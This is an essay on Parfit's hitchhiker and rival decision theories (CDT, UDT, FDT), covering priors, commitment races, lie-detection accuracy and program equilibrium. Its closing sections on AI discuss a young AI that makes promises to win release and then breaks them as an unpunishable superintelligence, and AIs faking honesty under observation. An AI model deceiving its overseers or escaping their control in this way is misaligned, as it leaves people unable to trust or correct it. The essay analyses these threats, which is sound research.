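*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) retells the case as one of ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay, because hacking a company that refuses costs him money and attracts the police. He nearly always leaves a company alone if it is known to refuse, but on rare occasions he misjudges it and it loses its data. The policy of refusing leads to that loss but protects the company the rest of the time. The post sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which of them is right.

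The reply that the known loss hardly ever happens is fairly good for Bomb, but it doesn't carry over to the hitchhiker. An agent with a policy of taking the left box almost never burns. A traveller with a policy of paying, however, reaches town 99 times in 100 and loses $1,000 each time, while one with a policy of refusing rarely gets a ride. A defender of paying therefore has to argue that the $1,000 is the price of the ride.

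Bomb is also a harder case for UDT than the hitchhiker. The traveller at the cash machine is alive because he was going to pay, whereas the agent looking at the bomb has gained nothing from its policy. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, which compares an agent's position with what it would have been without the policy, the traveller should pay and the agent in Bomb should take the right-hand box. Someone who rejects UDT and FDT because of Bomb can therefore still think the traveller should pay the driver.

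### Who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the claim that followers of FDT do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already being blackmailed, followers of CDT do far better. Over a lifetime, followers of FDT may do better because they face blackmail less often. Schwarz agrees that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but says the result still depends on the agent's environment. If somebody set out to give followers of FDT only bad options, the engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

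*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that for every being we can imagine who rewards followers of CDT, we can imagine another who rewards followers of FDT. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and the comparison then depends on cases where people respond only to what an agent does. A commenter objected that this begs the question, since one could equally call a predictor unfair if she punishes agents for taking the most useful option available. Neither point matters much in the hitchhiker case, because the driver cares only about getting her petrol money.

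Schwarz also describes a case where he thinks FDT gives bad results without anyone punishing its followers. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT who decides not to. One commenter said the story is inconsistent because the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way, so the father would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father's choice was the same as his.

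If Schwarz is right, FDT can recommend repaying a benefit even when the benefactor never considered whether the recipient would repay it. It would be enough that the father reached his decision in the same way as his son, without predicting anything about him. UDT's defenders would need to explain why this gives the son a reason, since they usually justify paying the driver by saying that she helps only people who will pay.

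Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. Two prisoners who each care about the other's sentence as much as their own will stay silent under CDT, and a proud man who would rather be ruined than give in won't pay a blackmailer. Such feelings probably explain why real people repay, but the dollar figures in the hitchhiker case already include the value of those feelings.

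### Whether the driver's judgement depends on his reasoning

MacAskill raises a different problem for FDT, about when a prediction depends on an agent's decision procedure. Suppose that Scots tend to leave the $1,000 in the predictor's second box and the English tend to take it. A predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. She doesn't simulate anyone's reasoning, so FDT would treat her success as a mere correlation and recommend taking the money. MacAskill thinks most real predictions would work this way. He also finds it implausible that a tiny change in how a predictor works could reverse what an agent should do.

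He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer whenever ours doesn't, and leaves it out whenever ours does. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculators compute different things. If it means the opposite there, they compute the same thing and write it differently. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct.

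A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* concluded that FDT would not recommend paying a human driver, because she reads the traveller's expression rather than running his algorithm. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a way around this objection. It treats the two calculators as equivalent because each one's answers can be translated into the other's. An agent should act on such a match only if it can find good evidence of one and gain by using it, and should otherwise follow CDT. A predictor who asks only about nationality fails this test, because the agent's decision doesn't change his nationality. On this view, the sudden switch that worries MacAskill occurs at the point where the prediction begins to depend on the decision.

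It is right to ask whether the driver responds to the traveller's conclusion. The driver needn't share the traveller's thoughts, as long as that conclusion shows in the traveller's face. But the proposal relies on ordinary judgement to decide what responds to what, so it gives up FDT's promise of a general rule.

### Whether policies and acts are separate questions

MacAskill thinks FDT isn't really a rival to CDT, because CDT is a standard for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over its life. He compares the difference to chess, where checkmate decides who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. One can also apply CDT to characters, rules and anything else whose effects one wants to assess, an approach MacAskill calls Global CDT. It implies that it is best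 to be the sort of person who pays the driver, but that refusing to pay is still the best act. Parfit called this rational irrationality, but MacAskill prefers not to, because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests leaving the word "rational" to the standard theories and using "commitment theory" for the study of what people should commit themselves to. On this view, everyone should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A traveller who has done so thinks, at the cash machine, that paying is irrational, but he can't bring himself to refuse and pays out of loyalty to his past self. The author claims that this gives the same practical advice as FDT without the strange claims about rationality, but says it isn't the view they finally accept.

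Both proposals preserve much of what attracts people to each side, but the traveller must still either pay or refuse at the cash machine. If he is still free to refuse and asks why he should be loyal to his past self, commitment theory supports only the answer that he was wise to become loyal, not that loyalty serves his aims now.

Demski rejects the claim that the two sides are asking different questions. Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by stating what an agent believes and can do at one moment. Demski thinks a proper description must also explain how an agent who reasons in a given way would come to be there. One can then put different decision procedures into the problem and see how each performs. He thinks it is unfair to criticise a procedure for its performance in a problem where the agent's beliefs don't match what happens when that procedure is put in. In the smoking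 lesion puzzle, for example, if everyone knowingly followed CDT, everyone would smoke, and the statistics linking smoking to the lesion could not be as described.

Demski illustrates this with a version of the transparent boxes in which the agent sees that the large box is empty. The predictor fills the large box for people who would leave the $1,000 behind even if they saw that the large box was empty. UDT recommends this policy. If the predictor is perfect, people who follow it never have to make that sacrifice, because they always find the large box full.

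The hitchhiker's case instead matches the version in which the large box is full and leaving the $1,000 makes the agent poorer. Travellers who follow UDT repeatedly pay the driver. But Demski's requirement helps them in another way. If the driver never errs, refusers can't reach town, so an objection that compares a payer in town with a refuser in town relies on a case that can't occur.

Demski also argues from the nature of agency that a single agent's decisions should not undermine each other, just as an animal's heart, teeth and habits work towards shared purposes. CDT can recommend decisions that do. In the desert, it may be worth $500 to the traveller to sign an irrevocable order to pay the driver, and in town it would be worth $500 to him to bribe a clerk to cancel it. A defender of CDT can say that each piece of advice was right when the traveller received it. But it is hard to see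 them as compatible parts of one account of how to pursue his aims, particularly since a driver who expected the bribe would never have stopped.

Demski allows that an agent that cares only about what happens in the actual world might refuse to pay Omega after losing the coin toss without being in conflict with itself. He says he hasn't fully worked this out.

### Where the prior comes from

UDT has a drawback, which Demski admits. The best policy for each problem depends on a prior, which the agent has to supply because its situation doesn't determine which one to use. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, although CDT also needs information about what causes what. Demski regards what the prior should be, including which mathematical truths it should contain, as one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT.

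MacAskill argued that judging by a prior is absurd even in ordinary choices. Suppose someone thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her prior, she should choose avocado. Demski replies that UDT compares policies, and the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. This is correct, and it shows that UDT departs from ordinary advice only where something else depends on what the agent would do.

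The choice of prior matters at the cash machine. Paying is better by $979,010 if the traveller uses the beliefs he had in the desert, but worse by $1,000 if he uses those he had when the car reached the city limits, because by then he already counted the rescue as certain. A defender of paying might say that the prior should come from before the driver made up her mind. But this rule needs a justification, and an act theorist will ask why the traveller should go back to that moment and not to another.

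Meacham suggests going back to the beliefs an agent would hold without any evidence, which avoids an arbitrary date. The traveller must then decide, before he knows anything about the world, how likely helpful drivers are compared with beings who reward cheats. Choosing a prior is even harder when it must cover mathematical facts. Suppose Omega had used a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and promised the $10,000 if the digit was even. The man works out that it is odd. If his prior treats the digit as unknown, a policy of paying the $100 has an expected value of $4,950. If his prior includes all of arithmetic, there was never any chance of the $10,000, and the policy's expected value is −$100.

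### Earlier selves

A more radical objection is that a person's past has no special claim on him. In 2015 the philosopher Brian Hedden defended time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for someone to believe or do at a given time depends only on his state of mind at that time. On this view, his own past opinions and plans, like anyone else's, may be good evidence, but they have no further authority over him.

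On this view, the traveller in town can regard his promise much as he would regard one made by a stranger who resembled him. He might learn something from the promise if he had forgotten why he made it, but he remembers, and he knows that paying will bring him nothing. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly says that people can safely ignore their earlier commitments, which are only recommendations from past selves.

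The time-slice view is a serious problem for McClennen's resolute traveller, who pays because he planned to, but less of a problem for UDT. A traveller who follows UDT can keep the prior as part of his present state of mind, which is one of the solutions Demski considers, and work out the best policy afresh at the cash machine, without deferring to an earlier self or having planned anything. The view does weaken Demski's argument about decisions that share a purpose, because if the traveller in the desert and the traveller in town are like two people, a conflict between them is no more surprising than one between any two people.

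Parfit had suggested, in a later part of *Reasons and Persons*, that a promise may bind a person less as he changes. Parfit's reason, as Beck (1989) explains in *Parfit and the Russians*, is that what matters in a person's survival is how strongly his present memories, aims and character connect to his earlier ones, which is a matter of degree. If the connections are weak enough, his earlier promise may be like one someone else made, and nobody can bind another person by promising.

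Parfit's example is about a change in the person who received a promise. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent. She refuses because she made her promise to the young man, and she thinks the middle-aged man can't release her from it.

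Beck objects that Parfit selectively applies the idea that a person can become a different self. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has also had some twenty years to change, so her promise, and even her marriage vows, may no longer bind her. Beck concludes that people who accepted Parfit's view could no longer sincerely make long-term promises.

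None of this helps the ordinary hitchhiker, who changes very little during the drive. But suppose the driver lets him pay thirty years later. On Parfit's view, the old man may have a weaker moral duty to her, but his policy reason depends on whether she foresaw what he would do as an old man and on how much he values the young man's rescue. If she is 99% accurate, he has a policy reason to pay $1,000 if he values the rescue at more than about $1,010. The rescue also gave him thirty years of life, however little he has in common with the young man.

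### Someone who changes his mind too late

A follower of CDT can see the advantage of being a payer, so he may decide to change how he makes decisions. But he has reason to become something slightly different from a follower of UDT. Suppose he can rewrite his decision procedure at noon. He may be stranded again in the afternoon, and any driver he meets will examine him as he then is, so making himself pay that driver could cause his rescue. He also owes $1,000, due this evening, to a driver who already rescued him this morning, and making himself pay her can only cause him to lose the money.

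CDT therefore recommends that he become someone who repays help only when the prediction behind it was based on what he was like after noon. Writers on the subject call the resulting agent "son-of-CDT". Whether this agent repays depends on when the predictor got her information, not on when the help arrives. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. At any point after the birth, a follower of CDT would see no advantage in binding himself to do what she rewards.

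*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats this as a minor problem for humans, because hardly anyone has predicted them closely enough for the difference to matter. That is reasonable in general, but it leaves out the person for whom the question is most pressing, a traveller who adopts policy choice in the car or at the cash machine, after the driver has judged him.

Whether he should pay depends partly on why he converted. If he adopted a policy of repaying only because of what it would gain him from then on, the policy gives him no reason to pay this driver, who helped him before he adopted it. If he has come to think that CDT was wrong all along, UDT applies to everything he now does, including repaying help he received before he converted.

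He still has to ask what the driver's help depended on. If she judged him only by what he believed at the roadside, she would have taken him whatever he was later persuaded of, and UDT gives him no reason to pay. If she also considered what he would conclude after more thought, her decision may have depended on the choice he is making now. By the test from the previous cases, he has reason to pay if paying rather than refusing made her at least about a tenth of a percentage point more likely to stop. Picking up a follower of CDT may not have been a mistake, because she may have foreseen that he would change his mind.

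An exchange in the comments on MacAskill's post shows how hard it is to persuade a selfish person who is converted late. One commenter said that an agent in Bomb would have wanted, before opening its eyes, to bind itself to take the left box. A second replied that the agent could say it had made no such commitment and that, given its selfish aims, it should now take the right box. The second commenter didn't know how to answer that agent. The first then suggested that the agent could adopt UDT from that moment on but care only about agents who had failed to commit and had seen the bomb, in which case UDT would recommend the right box. After his ride, a traveller could likewise follow UDT but choose to care only about travellers who had already reached town when they were converted, which would let him keep his $1,000.

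### Threats and commitment races

A policy that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Gauthier's later test rules out carrying out a threat that has failed, but UDT may recommend it. In the earlier example, two farmers have a lane that is worth $700 a year to each if they share its upkeep, and $400 to one who maintains it alone. If one of them will stop helping unless the other has a policy of letting the lane decay in response, that policy is worth $700 when it works and nothing when it fails. It is better than maintaining the lane alone if it works more than four times in seven, and a farmer who follows UDT should then let the lane decay even after the threat has failed.

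The other farmer can choose policies too. He might settle on never contributing, whatever anyone threatens. If his neighbour learns this in time, the neighbour does best to maintain the lane alone, and the farmer who settled first gets $1,000. Each therefore has a reason to settle on this policy early, and to do so before finding out what the other has done, because someone who finds out he is too late will want to give in.

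Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. Let *c* be the chance that the other farmer has settled blindly on never contributing. Settling blindly is worth $1,000 × (1 − *c*), because if both do so the lane decays and neither gets anything. Waiting to see is worth $700 × (1 − *c*) + $400 × *c*. Settling blindly is therefore better if *c* is less than 3/7. If both farmers think the other is likely to wait, neither waits, and they lose a lane worth $1,400 a year to them together. UDT does not prevent this, because it recommends whatever is best by each farmer's prior, and those priors may lead both to settle blindly.

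An ordinary promise to repay doesn't create such a race, because the driver and the traveller both gain if she knows what he will do. But they may race to commit to a price. The ride costs her $100. If she can predict him with 99% accuracy and commits to a fare of $900,000, a policy of paying is worth $99,000 to him and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000, so he should pay. An agent that pays whenever paying is the better policy can therefore end up paying nearly everything it has. If he had first committed to never paying more than $1,000, and she knew it, she would have done best to take him for $1,000. If both make these commitments without knowing the other's, she drives on and he dies.

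It can also be hard to tell a favour from a threat. In a case that Schwarz developed with a commenter, Alice pays Fred the $20 she owes him for walking her dog, and later asks him to give $9 back. She convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she hadn't predicted that a follower of FDT would return the $9. Returning it leaves him with $11, so FDT recommends it. If Alice routinely underpays everyone, the extra money was a kind of benefit. But if she underpays only because people like Fred will give money back to prevent it, he would do better with a policy of keeping what she owed him. The hitchhiker doesn't face this problem, because the driver owed him nothing and did nothing to put him in the desert.

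### Whether the traveller might be a simulation

Some philosophers and computer scientists think CDT can reach the best policy without a new rule of choice if the agent is unsure who it is. Suppose a predictor runs a simulation of an agent to decide whether to put $1,000,000 in a closed box. The agent can then take only that box, or also take $1,000 from another. Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent may be the simulation. If it is, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the box. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, the expected gain from leaving the $1,000 is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends leaving it.

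The calculation is more complicated when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose she is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, decides at random whether to fill the box if it lands heads, and runs the simulation if it lands tails. On one view, the agent should consider heads and tails equally likely, so it has a one in four chance of being the simulation. On another, it should give tails more weight because the agent then exists twice, which raises that chance to one in three. Leaving the $1,000 has a higher expected payoff on both views, by $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

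Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs of this kind make the best advance policy one that CDT allows. Their methods fail in some cases where a tiny change in how likely the agent is to do something abruptly changes what others do. Their model also gives the agent a single policy that can't vary with its state, so applying the idea to someone who acts after seeing that he has reached town requires a further step.

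With that step, the traveller would reason that he may exist only in the driver's imagination, since she has to imagine him at the cash machine to predict whether he would pay. Seeing the town would then not prove that he has been rescued. If the chance that he is imaginary is more than about one in a thousand, CDT recommends paying, because an imaginary traveller who pays causes the real one to survive.

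The same approach doesn't settle Bomb. Suppose the predictor's simulation always sees a bomb. An agent who expects to take the right box thinks it is about as likely to be real as simulated, so it does best to pay $100 and live. An agent who expects to take the left box thinks it is almost certainly simulated, because the predictor hardly ever leaves a bomb for such agents, so it does best to take the left box. The agent therefore does best to take whichever box it expects to take. In the hitchhiker case, by contrast, the traveller has reason to pay whether or not he expects to.

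Bentham's Bulldog makes two objections. One is that he can tell he isn't a simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Some people would reply that a sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious. That may be true when a predictor copies a whole mind, but the driver has only glanced at the traveller's face, and it is hard to believe that a glance created a conscious person.

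His other objection is that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real person. An imaginary traveller disappears once the driver has decided, whether or not he pays, so he gains nothing from the rescue of someone who resembles him. A comment below MacAskill's post makes the same point about Bomb, and adds that UDT avoids the problem only by judging whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". The simulation argument therefore gives the traveller a reason to pay only if he cares about the man in the desert whether or not he is that man.

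## Whether the truster can tell in advance who will pay

The policy argument gives a promiser reason to repay only if the truster is more likely to help someone who will repay than someone who won't. The hitchhiker story assumes a driver who correctly predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay 99 times in 100. Gauthier's constrained maximisers also had to recognise one another, and he left open the empirical question of how well people can do this.

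### How well people predict each other

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment in which strangers talked briefly, predicted one another's choices, and played a prisoner's dilemma once. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), who ran three follow-up studies, report that those predictions were more accurate than chance.

Most research on first impressions is less useful here. Sparks and colleagues think people judge faces and voices to forecast behaviour, but they point out that much of the evidence comes from situations in which nobody had much reason to deceive. In the 1993 experiment, the players knew the game was coming, so anyone who planned to defect had a motive to seem friendly first. Their partners still did better than chance at predicting who would defect.

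This doesn't show that the players could detect the kind of reasoning the policy argument concerns. A player who enjoyed talking with her partner may want him to do well, in which case she most wants to cooperate. If he predicted her choice by noticing that she liked him, he predicted it from her preferences. The driver, however, has to predict whether the traveller will pay despite preferring to keep the money.

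A truster can also predict better than chance who will pay without learning anything about how a particular person chooses. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan 1993) investigates whether exposure to economists' self-interest model changes how selfishly people behave. If it does, a driver could improve her guesses by asking travellers what they studied, but those guesses would not depend on how each traveller chooses, so they would give travellers no policy reason to pay.

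### What 54% accuracy would justify

In a 2006 meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Under UDT, paying is the better policy when its cost, as a share of the benefit, is below (2*p* − 1)/*p*, where *p* is the truster's accuracy. If *p* is 0.54, the threshold is 0.08/0.54, or about 15%. The traveller's fare is only 0.1% of what the rescue is worth to him, so he should pay even a driver who is this bad at spotting lies. A promiser who faces the same driver but whose cost is above the threshold would do better to refuse.

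| Case | Benefit of being helped | Cost of repaying | Accuracy at which repaying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 50.03% |
| Hume's farmers | $500 | $100 | 55.6% |
| EconPort's laboratory game | $15 | $7.50 | 66.7% |

Suppose the neighbour of Hume's farmer can predict with 54% accuracy whether the farmer will return help. A policy of returning help is then worth 0.54 × $400 = $216 to the farmer, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.46 × $500 = $230. So he should refuse, but a slightly more accurate neighbour would change the answer. Topper gives the driver 70% accuracy, at which a promiser should pay up to 57% of the benefit. That would be enough to justify paying in all three cases.

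These calculations assume that the truster judges payers and refusers equally accurately. If she instead believes 61% of true promises and 53% of false ones, she is still right 54% of the time when half the promises are false, but the most it is worth paying falls to (0.61 − 0.53)/0.61, or about 13% of the benefit.

### Why lie detection is an imperfect stand-in

Testing for insincerity with a lie detector doesn't show a truster what someone will do, because a sincere promiser may still change his mind.

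A truster may also know much more than a judge in a laboratory, who typically watches a stranger for a few minutes. A farmer who has lived beside his neighbour for twenty years has seen how the neighbour treats people who can do nothing more for him. That may help the farmer predict the neighbour's behaviour correctly far more than 54% of the time. But a person with his life at stake has more reason to lie well than a student lying for an experimenter.

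The way someone promises may matter too. A comment on Kaarel's post *Honorable AI* summarises a 2010 experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, in which people who promised in their own words were more likely to treat the truster well, but people who made a "bare promise", roughly by ticking a box, were not. A driver may therefore learn more by letting the traveller promise in his own words than by handing him a form.

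People who intend to cheat have a motive to fake any sign of trustworthiness that others can detect. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an evolutionary arms race between reading other people's intentions and manipulating how others read one's own. Frank argued in 1988 that natural selection favours closer scrutiny when cheats do more damage. By a parallel argument, it favours better deception when cheating brings larger gains. The race may end in a standoff, but one side could also gain an advantage.

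Topper is fairly optimistic that trusters can tell who will pay, since there would be little to poker beyond studying the cards if people's faces revealed nothing about their plans. Topper also suggests that one way to avoid looking untrustworthy is to be trustworthy, and that norms such as honour may have evolved this way. This is plausible, but it supports only a modest claim about people in general, and the table shows how much depends on the truster's exact accuracy when the price is high.

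### When the truster does better to ignore her own judgement

The threshold depends on the truster acting on her prediction of whether she will be paid. A driver whose predictions are right only 54% of the time might sensibly ignore them. She gains $900 from a traveller who pays and loses $100 on one who refuses, so stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of payment is above one in ten.

Suppose half of all travellers would pay. Of those the truster judges to be refusers, 46% would still pay, so she expects to gain $360 from each. She therefore takes everyone. Since no traveller's ride depends on whether he will pay, none has a policy reason to pay.

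At this accuracy, the driver's judgement affects whom she takes only if between about 8.6% and 11.5% of travellers would pay. Below that range she takes nobody, and above it she takes everybody, which leaves refusers $1,000 better off than payers. If travellers copied whichever policy was doing better, the share of payers would therefore settle near 11.5%. If she were 99% accurate, her judgement would matter between about 0.1% and 92%, and the share of payers would settle near 92%.

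The traveller needs a driver who can tell payers from refusers well enough to affect her decision. Her ability matters less if she must pick one traveller from many, because she will then choose whoever looks most likely to pay, even if her judgement is poor.

### Programs that can read each other

The case is clearer for computer programs, because one program can inspect another's code. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2014 their institute, MIRI, published a paper on tournaments in which programs read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma.

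A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Against a program that never cooperates, it finds no such proof, so it doesn't cooperate either.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. They can find these proofs because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a suitable formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

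If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. This if-then claim can itself be proved from the code, so Löb's theorem implies that there is such a proof. Both programs therefore find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better to defect. MIRI therefore designed PrudentBot, which exploits some programs of that kind but still cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it. Yudkowsky and Soares use proof as a simplified model of high-confidence reasoning, and don't expect real AI systems to rely on proofs.

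A truster who helps first has a simpler problem than FairBot, because the promiser will already know what she did when he chooses whether to pay. She only has to prove that his program outputs "pay" after he has been helped. If she helps nobody without such a proof, she won't help a program that would refuse to pay, or one that would pay but whose code is too tangled for her to prove it. She also has to know that the code she reads is the code that will run when payment is due.

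### An evolutionary model

Topper simulated what happens when agents can partly read each other and successful ones multiply. In one simulation, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

At the start, a third of the agents always defect (as CDT recommends), a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Each agent gets a signal of its opponent's type that is correct 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent, since their choices then probably depend on the same procedure. Otherwise they defect. In the first generation, FDT agents score 6.8 on average, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. After each generation of 100 rounds, the simulation tends to copy high scorers and remove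 low scorers, and changes a few agents' types at random, and FDT eventually dominates the population.

The result depended on how often the signal was correct. At 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65%, they began to have an advantage. Topper calls the required ability modest, but a random guess among the three types would be right a third of the time, so the agents had to be right nearly twice as often.

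FDT also won when defectors started as about nine-tenths of the population, but only because the simulation kept changing agents' types at random. Without those changes, the proportions stayed roughly where they began. A small group of agents who cooperate only with each other gains little if its members rarely meet, or can't be confident that they have met another member.

Another simulation is closer to repayment because it uses the transparent boxes, which Topper treats as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. The large box is worth 10,000 and the small one 1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT took over quickly. FDT had also taken over after 200 generations in a population that began with only CDT agents. When Topper chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs, and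 the lowest accuracy among those three was about 69%.

Topper's predictor fills the large box according to her prediction, however many agents of each type there are. But once most travellers were payers, a driver who wanted to make money would also take those who looked like refusers, and refusing would become profitable again.

Agents in the simulations also cannot learn to fake their signals. Suppose an agent that always defects could give off an FDT agent's signal in a population where everyone else is an FDT agent. Its opponent would cooperate nine times in ten, giving it 10 each time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 9.4. The FDT agents average only 6.7 with each other, so such impostors would spread until the signal stopped being reliable, as in the arms race between reading people and manipulating them.

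Topper hoped that an empirical test would help settle the philosophical dispute over whether it is rational to pay. The simulations show that payers prosper where others can recognise them, but Parfit and MacAskill could accept this and still say that paying is irrational. The accuracy of the signals is an assumption of the model, so the simulations give no evidence that real trusters can read real promisers this well.

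### Whether an AI would keep an early promise

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2017 that the traveller should pay. In the supplement, they argue that an AI in a similar position would not pay. They imagine a young AI that people can still shut down, but that could grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The AI is indifferent to what people want. It promises that if they let it grow, it will spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Once it has grown, nobody will be able to punish it for breaking its word.

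Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to keep its word out of honour. They suggest that a good reputation helped our ancestors, but that evolution could more easily give people a general dislike of cheating than a precise sense of when cheating would harm them. People therefore sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Training an AI is a different process, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would happen to produce the same dislike of cheating.

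They also think the AI would have no practical reason to repay. As with the driver, it would have such a reason only if people would have refused to release an AI that was going to break its promise. But people can't tell by examining a young AI what it will do once it is a superintelligence. Looking back, the superintelligence could conclude that they would have released any AI that made the promise, so it would keep everything.

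Even if the young AI really has committed itself, people would hear the same words from an AI that was lying or had misjudged its own future conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, he should buy it only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A salesman's assurance shouldn't raise his estimate of that chance if the salesman can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars. The AI could offer people tools for checking its honesty, but they would then have to judge whether the tools worked.

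Even a truster who could read the young AI perfectly might not be able to tell whether it will pay later. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should regard it as a different person from the superintelligence it becomes. Most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at the age of four, because they now understand much more. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against pressing this comparison too far, but it raises the problem of changed selves in an extreme form, because the truster has to predict what the superintelligence will do from what the young AI is like.

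How accurately people must judge the AI for it to have reason to keep its promise depends on how much it promises. Suppose that it values resources in proportion to their amount and gets nothing if people don't release it. If it promises them half of everything, they need to be right more than two-thirds of the time. If it promises 1%, they need to be right only about 50.3% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even a small quantity of resources to keep its word. Even poor judges could give an agent that chooses policies reason to keep such a small promise, so for that kind of agent the claim requires that people's decision have almost nothing to do with what the mature AI would do. That might be the case if any AI clever enough to grow into a superintelligence could also fool them.

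### Looking for an honest agent

*Honorable AI* is more optimistic about such a deal. It proposes finding an extremely honest AI of roughly human ability. People would ask it to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence for 1,000 years, while disturbing human life as little as possible, and then to leave half the universe to humans. If it promised to do this, they would let it act in the world and become more capable.

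According to the post, an agent could keep this promise if it never lies and can turn itself into someone who will do what it has decided. If such an agent prefers the deal to nothing, it commits itself so that it can truthfully say yes, and later does what it said. This is a case of binding if the commitment removes the agent's later choice, but if the agent remains free to break its word, it resembles McClennen's resolute traveller.

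On this account, people need to have found an honest AI beforehand, but they don't need to be able to catch it lying at the moment it promises. The author imagines simulating the evolution of whole societies of AIs, without telling them about the outside world, and studying what they say to each other. The researchers would look for an individual with a good record of keeping promises that had thought carefully about problems like Parfit's hitchhiker and decided to be honest. They would reject any AI whose views were unclear.

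The author estimates that perhaps one in ten billion human-level minds produced by such evolutions would be suitable, and thinks this is high compared with the chance of finding one that shares human values. A commenter puts the proportion much higher, between one in a thousand and one in ten million. At the author's figure, a test for honesty that passed every suitable mind and only one in a billion unsuitable minds would still let through ten impostors for every honest agent. The AIs would also have a reason to pretend if they suspected that someone outside was looking for honest ones.

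The commenter TsviBT objects that an agent would more naturally be honest only with those who can tell whether it is honest. The driver in Parfit's case is very good at this, but people would be bad at predicting what an alien mind will do. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly hold that a realistic AI would keep its deals only with agents that can distinguish those who keep deals from those who break them.

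The author replies by changing the hitchhiker case in steps. In the first version, the driver judges the traveller through binoculars before he knows she is there. In the second, she can't read his face but has a long-range microphone, and he is talking to himself about what he would do if someone rescued him. She isn't infallible, but she can usually tell whether he means it, and she leaves behind anyone who is hard to judge. People listening to the private discussions of a simulated society would be in a similar position.

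The microphone example is a good reply to the claim that only a near-perfect predictor can give a promiser reason to pay, but it works less well if the traveller's private remarks are a poor guide to what he will do. TsviBT suspects that very similar agents might sincerely praise honour among themselves without revealing much about how they would treat a different species, in which case overhearing them wouldn't help.

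They also disagree about what happens as the agent grows. TsviBT thinks that someone who became much wiser should reconsider promises made to aliens and break some of them, for example to prevent a great harm. The author answers that the AI might not have to grow much. A person who could run 100 times faster and make copies of themselves might get AI banned within about a year, so the agreement could forbid the AI to improve itself much until the work was done. Asking the AI to keep its promise would then be more like asking an adult to keep a promise from last year than one from early childhood.

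*Honorable AI* admits that it is uncertain whether the truster can tell in advance who will pay. Its author thinks most people would probably lose their values if they suddenly had many ways to improve themselves, although a careful person might not. In the comments, the author can't name anyone more than 90% likely to make such a promise to aliens and keep it, and doesn't yet feel able to make it honestly.

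Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people who understood AI minds well enough could make deals with them. *Honorable AI* accepts that nobody has a version of its plan that would work before someone else builds a dangerous AI. The two sides disagree about how well people could read an honest agent and how long its commitment would last as it changed. Both positions would give people reason to refuse an offer from an AI they barely understood if they had to decide soon.

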